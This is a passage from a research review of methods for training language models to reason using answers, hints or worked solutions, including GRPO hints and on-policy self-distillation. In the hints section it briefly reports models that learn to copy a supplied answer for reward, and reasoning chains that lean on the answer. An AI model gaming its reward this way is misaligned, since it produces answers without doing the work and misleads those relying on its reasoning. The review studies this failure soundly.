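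Zhang and colleagues also checked the reasoning itself, which most of this research does not. GPT-5.4 read 30 chains of each kind and marked those with serious errors or an apparent reliance on the supplied answer:

| Chains | Faulty before filtering | Faulty after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind | 1 of 30 | – |
| Answer in the prompt | 5 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Repaired | 8 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

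All of them came from chains with correct final answers. The answer-conditioned chains had more faults, but they were also for harder problems, so giving the model the answer may not have caused the extra faults.

The filter's benefit is probably smaller than the last row suggests. Of 30 discarded chains, the judge found 17 (57%) faulty and 13 acceptable. If a filter removes a fifth of the chains and 57% of those are faulty, the faulty share should fall from 27% to about 19%. That is about six chains in 30, compared with three in the last row, though either figure is plausible with samples this small.

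### Hints that leave out the answer

In reinforcement learning, the bare answer creates a further problem, because the model can earn the full reward by copying it. But without help, the model learns nothing from the hardest problems. GRPO, the training method described earlier, scores each attempt by

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation,

where the average is over all attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model doesn't change.

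In *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) replace the answer with a hint. Before training, the model receives each question with its answer and explains why the answer is correct. It then turns the explanation into a short hint that names the key idea without giving steps or results. During training, the model first tries each problem without the hint. If all its attempts fail, it tries again, using the hint in all but one of the new attempts. At test time, it gets no hints.

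All three models scored slightly higher than they did with ordinary GRPO. Averaged over six tests, the gains were 1.6 points for a 3B Llama model, 1.8 for OctoThinker-3B and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. When OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the hints, the gain for Llama rose to 3.4 points.

Chen and colleagues also compared four kinds of help. Abstract hints worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution, then a full explanation of the answer. The bare answer worked worst, even though the prompt included an instruction not to accept it blindly. Given the bare answer, the model learned to output it, which doesn't help with problems where no answer is supplied.

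The ranking doesn't simply follow how much the help reveals about the solution. One question asks how much heat the electrolysis of water can take in, with options of 237, 286, 163 and 49 kJ. The model's own hint was to find the difference between the total energy needed and the useful energy available, which are 286 and 237 kJ. Anyone who recognizes those two quantities only has to subtract. The correct letter, D, reveals nothing about the method, but a model can copy it for a reward, whereas it still has to work out the answer from the hint.

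Hints lowered the model's accuracy when it didn't need them. On MATH-500, Llama scored 56.9% with ordinary GRPO, 58.0% with hints only for problems it had failed, and 53.1% with hints for every problem. In both hinted cases, the hints began only after ordinary training had stopped producing gains. When hints for failed problems were given from the start, Llama scored 56.1%.

Chen and colleagues argue that hints also let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Before training, Llama answered 67.2% of GPQA questions correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. The figure fell below 64% after training with ordinary GRPO and rose to 69.7% after training with the model's own hints. This is weak evidence, because GPQA questions have four options and a model with so many attempts can easily pick the right one by luck.

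They did not grade the steps, but they published one pair of solutions by Qwen3-4B to the problem of evaluating √(9 + 8 cos 20°) − sec 20°. After ordinary GRPO, the model wrote that it was omitting the simplification "for brevity" and answered 2. After training with hints, it calculated a value of 2.9998 and guessed that the answer was 3. It then set c = cos 20°, reduced the claim to 8c³ − 6c − 1 = 0, and confirmed this with the triple-angle formula for cosine. The model worked backward from an answer it had found itself, and its proof is valid, but a single chosen example can't show how often this happens.

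## Can a copy of the model that sees the solution teach one that does not?

When a copy of a model sees a worked solution, it can solve many problems that the model normally fails, but a student trained to match the predictions of this copy, the teacher, improves much less. Most of the reported gains on competition mathematics are small, and much of the gain can remain when the teacher doesn't see the solution. A teacher that sees only the final answer can leave the student worse than it was before training.

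### Scoring the student's attempt

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, proposed on-policy self-distillation as a way to learn from worked solutions without imitating them. In their example, the problem is to find the derivative of f(x) = 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The student's prompt contains only the problem. The teacher's prompt adds the solution, which derives f′(x) = 6x + 2 and then f′(2) = 14, and asks the teacher to solve the problem using its own approach. The teacher never writes anything, though. One round of training works like this:

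1. The student writes an attempt of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. At each position in the attempt, the student and the teacher each assign a probability to every token that could come next. Both read the attempt up to that point, but only the teacher reads the solution.
3. A program measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce the difference, while the teacher stays frozen.

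Suppose the student has written "f′(2) = 6 · 2 +" and assigns similar probabilities to 2 and 5 as the next number. The teacher puts nearly all its probability on 2, so training makes the student more likely to write 2 there.

The difference at position n is the forward KL divergence,

Dₙ = Σ p_T(v) · log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. It is zero when the two agree. The loss is the average of Dₙ over the attempt. Zhao and colleagues found that differences in style, such as a preference for certain connecting words, could outweigh differences in the mathematics, so they cap the contribution of each token. Later experiments use a cap of 0.05.

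This gives the student far more feedback than GRPO, which rewards or penalises a whole attempt at once. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of the method, reports that the models Zhao and colleagues used have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. An attempt of 1,024 tokens therefore yields about 150 million comparisons.

### The reported gains

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them without solutions on three mathematics competitions. These are the average scores:

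| Model | Before training | Fine-tuned on the solutions | GRPO (best) | Self-distillation (100 steps) | Self-distillation (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The "best" columns report the highest score reached at any point in training, which makes both methods look better than they are. After 100 steps, self-distillation had added 5.4 points for the smallest model, but only 0.2 and 1.6 points for the larger ones. It generated much less text than GRPO, with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem instead of eight attempts of up to 16,000. Robert and Qader also caution that a competition like AIME has only 30 questions, so one question changes a single-attempt score by more than three points.

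*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt instead of a reference solution. When a program fails, for example, the teacher sees the error message. It may also see a successful attempt by the student at the same problem. On programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, this method averaged 70.2% and GRPO averaged 66.6%.

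The two kinds of feedback worked better together. In a shorter programming run, the student scored 39.9% when the teacher saw only error messages, 42.6% when it saw only successful attempts, and 48.3% when it saw both. An error message shows what went wrong in a particular attempt, which a reference solution cannot do.

### What the teacher can do with the solution

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) at Meta examined how giving the teacher a worked solution might help the student. Using the same three Qwen3 models, they checked whether the teacher could use the solution, whether its predictions then favoured correct reasoning, whether the student learned from those predictions, and whether the student could use what it had learned without help.

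The teacher was able to use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal had each model make four more attempts at problems it had failed twelve times in a row. They also cut off failed attempts just after an error and had the model continue. They counted a continuation as a recovery only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution. This standard is stricter than the one in Hossain and colleagues' recovery test, which required only a matching final answer.

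| Teacher's prompt | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard problems solved** | | | |
| Problem only | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Solution to another problem | 1.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Correct solution | 40.5% | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| **Recovery after an error** | | | |
| Problem only | 48.5% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Solution to another problem | 41.5% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| Correct solution | 74.5% | 88.5% | 88.5% |

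On the hard problems, a third of the improved responses closely copied the supplied solution, and fewer than half gave a self-contained derivation.

The solution helped the teacher much less with detecting errors. Qiu and Agarwal tested each model on 200 pairs of partial attempts, with one attempt in each pair ending before an error and the other after it, and asked whether each attempt was correct so far. With the solution in its prompt, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. The 4B and 8B models flagged fewer of them with the solution than without it. Unreadable responses counted as wrong, which lowered the scores somewhat, but the result fits the PRMBench pilot, where having the answer barely helped models locate the first bad step. A teacher can recover from an error it hasn't detected by solving the problem again from the supplied solution.

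### Do its predictions favour correct reasoning?

Adding the solution to the teacher's prompt changed its predictions in every setting Qiu and Agarwal tried. If the change reflected the quality of the reasoning, the teacher's predictions should differ more from an incorrect attempt than from a correct one at the same problem. In most settings, the size of this difference identified the incorrect attempt little better than chance.

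They also tried using the teacher to choose between continuations. Starting just before a known error, the student wrote four possible next passages. One method selected the passage to which the student gave the highest likelihood, and the other selected the passage whose likelihood rose most when the teacher scored it. For the 1.7B model, the teacher's choices led to a correct solution 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the student's. The larger models showed no clear difference, with 74.3% for the teacher's choices against 73.7% for the student's, and 79.3% against 80.5%.

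So seeing the solution changes the teacher's predictions but doesn't reliably make them better guidance. Qiu and Agarwal acknowledge that a measure averaged over hundreds of tokens could miss useful advice at a few of them. But choosing between short passages tests local advice more closely, and the larger models gained nothing from it.

### Training with and without the solution

In the original method, the teacher's prompt includes the solution and also turns on Qwen3's thinking mode, in which a model writes a long block of reasoning before its reply. The student practises with that mode off, so an improvement could come from the solution, the difference in mode, or both.

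To separate the effect of seeing the solution from that of thinking mode, Qiu and Agarwal trained students with a thinking-mode teacher that saw only the problem. After 100 training steps, when tested with thinking mode off, these students averaged 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 points more at the three model sizes than students whose teacher also saw the solution. The difference for the smallest model could be due to chance. After 20 steps, the students whose teacher saw the solution had been 1 to 2 points ahead. When students were tested with thinking mode on, the differences were small and mixed.

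Qiu and Agarwal call this pattern reasoning arbitrage. A model already reasons better in thinking mode, and training carries some of that behaviour over to its ordinary replies, whether or not the teacher sees a solution, but this transfer was limited. After repeated training on questions that the students had failed sixteen times with thinking mode off, they got 3% to 7% of attempts right with it off, compared with 62% to 78% with it on. These question sets were small, so the students had received at most about 30 training updates.

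Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, made a similar comparison and, like Zhao and colleagues, tested with thinking mode on. Averaged over the three model sizes, scores rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher saw the solution and to 55.4% when it did not. Nearly all of the improvement without the solution came from the 1.7B model. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026), a teacher given a worked solution to a different problem could also improve the student.

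When the teacher and the student both use thinking mode, the only difference between them is that the teacher sees the solution. Without it, the teacher would make exactly the same predictions as the student at the start, so the loss would be zero and training would change nothing. In this setting, Qiu and Agarwal found that 100 steps of the standard method lowered scores by 1.9 to 3.6 points, so the net effect of the solution was harmful.

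In the final stage, they trained students directly on corrections. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, marked an error in each failed attempt and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher, with the solution and the instruction in its prompt, then wrote a correction from the marked error onward. Students trained on these corrections became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but when they had to continue from an error on their own, they did worse than students trained by ordinary self-distillation. This recovery test used only 25 and 20 problems, which the models already solved 86% to 92% of the time, so it could hardly have shown an improvement. Training on corrections alone also reduced the average score on five competitions by 7.3 points for the 4B model and 2.4 for the 8B model.

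### Full solution, bare answer or unrelated solution

Li and colleagues varied what the teacher saw but kept it in the same mode as the student, which rules out reasoning arbitrage. The teacher received a full worked solution, only the correct final answer, or another problem together with its solution. They trained five models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on four mathematics competitions. Before training, the models averaged 49.6% and solved 70.5% of the problems at least once in eight tries.

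| Training attempts | Teacher's extra context | Average score | Solved at least once in 8 tries | Average response (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 256 tokens | Full solution | 50.5% (+0.9) | 71.5% (+1.0) | 16,200 |
| | Unrelated solution | 48.9% (−0.7) | 69.7% (−0.8) | 15,400 |
| | Answer only | 45.9% (−3.7) | 65.7% (−4.8) | 16,300 |
| Up to 1,024 tokens | Full solution | 48.6% (−1.0) | 69.3% (−1.2) | 16,400 |
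| | Unrelated solution | 48.5% (−1.0) | 67.7% (−2.8) | 18,000 |
| | Answer only | 44.6% (−5.0) | 65.7% (−4.8) | 17,700 |

The bare answer was the worst of the three. With longer attempts, the solution to the right problem was hardly better on average than the solution to the wrong one. The default setup used a single random seed, so differences of about a point may be noise. The losses with the bare answer are larger than that and appear at both attempt lengths.

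The effect also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With longer attempts, the bare answer lowered the score of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, from 63.5% to 57.6%, while Qwen3-1.7B's score rose slightly, from 34.0% to 35.1%.

Whether the answer was correct seemed to matter little. Li and colleagues took problems with whole-number answers and gave the teacher either the correct number or a wrong one. After 50 steps, Qwen3-1.7B scored 39.9% with correct answers, and 42.2% and 40.8% with two kinds of wrong answer. In the same three conditions, OLMo-3-7B-Think scored 57.4%, 58.9% and 56.9%, all well below its starting score. If the students had been learning from the content of the answers, they should have scored clearly lower with wrong ones.

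A weak training signal doesn't obviously explain the losses either. The bare answer caused the largest losses, even though it changed the teacher's predictions less than the other contexts did. Across ten models, the teacher's and the student's most likely next tokens agreed at 98% of positions when the teacher saw the bare answer, 95% when it saw an unrelated solution and 93% when it saw the full solution. Li and colleagues suggest that a known answer can act like an instruction to reconsider the reasoning so far, but they did not test this separately.

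Giving the teacher more detail didn't reliably help. When the teacher saw a long chain of thought alongside the solution, Qwen3-1.7B's score fell from 35.3% to 30.8%, and OLMo-3-7B-Think's barely changed.

### The student can only learn an average

One proposed cause is that the teacher's next token may depend on the solution, while the student must make the same prediction for every solution compatible with what it can see. Hossain and colleagues prove that the student's best prediction is the average of the teacher's predictions over those solutions.

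Let z be the question and the attempt so far, let q_r be the teacher's next-token probabilities when it sees solution r, and let p be the student's. Write q̄ for the average of q_r over the possible solutions. The student's expected loss then splits into two parts:

E[KL(q_r ‖ p)] = E[KL(q_r ‖ q̄)] + KL(q̄ ‖ p).

The first part doesn't involve the student, so training can't reduce it. The second part is zero only when p = q̄. The remaining loss is then I(A; R | Z = z), the information that the teacher's next token A carries about the solution R beyond what the student can see.

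Suppose the student has written "let us test" on a set of problems that it cannot yet tell apart. The answer is 79 for half of them and 83 for the other half, and the teacher always writes the right one next. The student minimizes its loss by giving each number a probability of one half, which leaves one bit of loss however long it trains. It learns to write a number after "let us test", but not how to work out which number is right.

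Hossain and colleagues point out that the question determines its solution, so a strong enough student could work out what the teacher knows. The limit applies only to information the student fails to infer. This could be one reason a teacher's help is hard to pass on for the hardest problems.

Averaging is not necessarily harmful. If the teacher followed Bayes' rule exactly when using the solution, and if solutions occurred as often as the student expected, the average would equal the student's existing prediction and training would change nothing. The student could still learn from solutions it hadn't expected. Much of the harm may therefore come from how a model writes when its prompt contains a solution, since that writing may not follow Bayes' rule.

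Measurements by Hossain and colleagues support this suspicion. For the 1.7B model, thinking mode accounted for 55% of the gap between teacher and student, and the instructions and empty space for a solution accounted for another 15%. The solution's content accounted for the remaining 30%, and for only 17% in the 4B model. A student trained to close the whole gap will mostly learn the teacher's format.

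The cap on each token's contribution creates a separate problem. A token reaches the cap only if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. Its own term in the loss then stops raising its logit, while the other terms lower it. The token's probability may still rise, because all the logits change together, but the cap weakens the teacher's training signal where it is strongest. The cap can't fully explain the decline in scores, since Qiu and Agarwal also saw a decline in a run without it.

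### Fewer expressions of doubt

A model that has the solution in its prompt has little reason to hesitate. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, counted ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 100 fairly hard mathematics problems with increasing amounts of help:

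| Help in the prompt | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its thinking | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

Most of the fall from 182.5 to 8.8 comes from shorter responses, but the rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by two-thirds.

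A student that imitates this confidence does so without seeing the solution that justifies it. Kim and colleagues trained the same model with Hübotter and colleagues' version of self-distillation, giving the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems. Performance on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised the score from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the thinking from the teacher's solutions made the drop smaller but did not eliminate it. Fine-tuning the model directly on reasoning chains written with the solution in view also hurt its performance badly, as in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

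In chemistry, the same method shortened responses and improved scores. Hübotter and colleagues used it to raise Qwen3-8B's score from 41.2% to 80.9%, compared with 74.5% for GRPO. They show a GRPO response that contains "Wait" 25 times and repeats one calculation four times, so some of the hesitation that the method removes is evidently wasted.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to the range of problems. When training and test questions are similar, the student can learn short, confident reasoning that works for most of them. Competition mathematics is more varied, so a model needs to notice when its approach to an unfamiliar problem is failing. This explanation is plausible, but providing the solution changed the length, content and tone of the responses together, so these comparisons don't show that the lack of doubt caused the losses.

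### Scoring an error does not locate it

In self-distillation, a teacher that has the solution is supposed to disagree with the student at the point where the student goes wrong. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested this on incorrect attempts at logic puzzles and mathematics problems. One model marked the faulty sentences, and an error counted only if two judge models both accepted it. For two of the three models tested, one of the judges was the same model that had marked the errors. Maniparambil and colleagues then compared how much the teacher disagreed with the student in the 20 tokens after the first error and after sound sentences in the same attempt.

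Putting the reference solution in the teacher's prompt changed its predictions about as much at the student's error as elsewhere. Across three models and three sets of problems, the change at the error differed from the change elsewhere by between −0.17 and +0.21 standard deviations. The teacher also didn't reliably lower the probability of the student's mistaken words. To find the mistake, a model has to compare the attempt with the solution and find where they differ, and Maniparambil and colleagues argue that predicting the next token doesn't make it do this.

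Their remedy is to have a model write a critique first. The critic reads the problem, the attempt and the reference solution, then quotes each faulty sentence and describes the error. The teacher then scores the attempt with the critique in its prompt instead of the solution.

In one puzzle, every inhabitant of an island is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Liam says it is not true that Yara is a knave if and only if she is a knight. Everyone is exactly one of the two, so Liam's statement is true and he is a knight. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, overlooked the "not" and concluded that Liam was a knave. GPT-5.2's critique quoted this conclusion and explained the mistake. When Qwen3-1.7B criticised its own attempt, it quoted "Liam is a knave", called it correct, and then copied out the reference answer, in which Liam is a knight.

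When GPT-5.2 wrote the critiques, the teacher's extra reaction at the error rose to between 0.63 and 1.20 standard deviations, and the probability of the student's mistaken words fell. The models' own critiques had a weaker effect, between 0.13 and 0.54. On the logic puzzles, the teacher also predicted words like "Wait" or "But" at 24% of the positions examined after an error when it was given the critique, compared with 5% when it was given the reference solution.

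The benefit depends on the critic. GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence close to a real error in 57% to 67% of attempts, but Qwen3-1.7B did so in only about 20% of its own attempts. This is consistent with the low detection rates Qiu and Agarwal found, even though their models could also reason before answering. Writing out a search for errors helps, but small models are not very good at searching.

In training, critiques alone worked no better than reference solutions alone, but combining the two worked better than either. Maniparambil and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 knights-and-knaves puzzles and tested it on larger ones. It scored 50.9% with GRPO alone, 56.7% with a teacher that saw the reference solution, and about 56.4% with GRPO and critiques. With both the teacher and critiques, it scored 60.6% when GPT-5-mini wrote the critiques and 59.3% when the model wrote its own.

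So a teacher that barely reacted to the errors still improved the student by almost six points. Either its predictions were useful in ways the error test doesn't measure, or the improvement had little to do with correcting mistakes. All the critics had also seen the reference solution, so these results don't show that a model can find its errors without it.

### Which changes help?

Hossain and colleagues propose training only on attempts that succeed. Their method, OASIS, has the student attempt each problem eight times, uses the known answer only to check those attempts, and keeps the shortest one with a correct final answer. The teacher scores that attempt while seeing another of the student's attempts, usually one that didn't reach the correct answer, instead of a worked solution.

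| Gain over the starting model | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-distillation | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

OASIS's advantage over the best scores that Zhao and colleagues reported nearly disappears at 4B (63.7% against 63.6%) and is about one point at 8B. OASIS reaches its scores without written solutions, but it has to generate many more attempts. Hossain and colleagues also found that the teacher's extra context makes little difference to its predictions on successful attempts. The gain therefore probably comes from the choice of attempts, and perhaps from the teacher's thinking mode, rather than from that context.

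The best evidence that the solution can help comes from Purified OPSD, a variant by Zhanming Shen and colleagues that Qiu and Agarwal included in their audit. It discounts preferences that the teacher gets from the solution text alone and keeps the training target close to what the original model would predict from the problem. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, it raised Qwen3's scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while the standard method lowered them. In a test that changed only the teacher's targets, OLMo-3-7B-Think rose from 55.8% to 58.5% with the purified version and fell to 52.4% with the standard one. A teacher without the solution would have changed nothing in this setting, so these gains depend on the solution.

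Shorter attempts also limit the damage. The teacher and the student disagree most near the beginning of an attempt. Li and colleagues got better results from training on the first 256 tokens than on the last 256. With full solutions and attempts of at most 256 tokens, Qwen3-1.7B gained 4.1 points and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct gained 3.4, but Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a stronger reasoning model, lost 5.1.

The method can also fail on a model that has just learned to reason. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a basic version of Qwen3-4B on mathematical reasoning, which raised its score from 7.3% to 34.7%. Self-distillation then reduced the score to 2.0%, mostly because the model's responses became very long and stopped following the required format.

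Short training time may be the strongest argument for using self-distillation on small models. In a matched comparison on mathematics, 50 steps of self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B from 34.0% to 38.0% in less than one hour of processor time, while GRPO took 114 hours to reach 37.1%. Self-distillation took 1.1 hours for the 4B model and 2.2 hours for the 8B model, less than 1% of the time GRPO needed, but it lowered their scores by 2.2 and 3.3 points.
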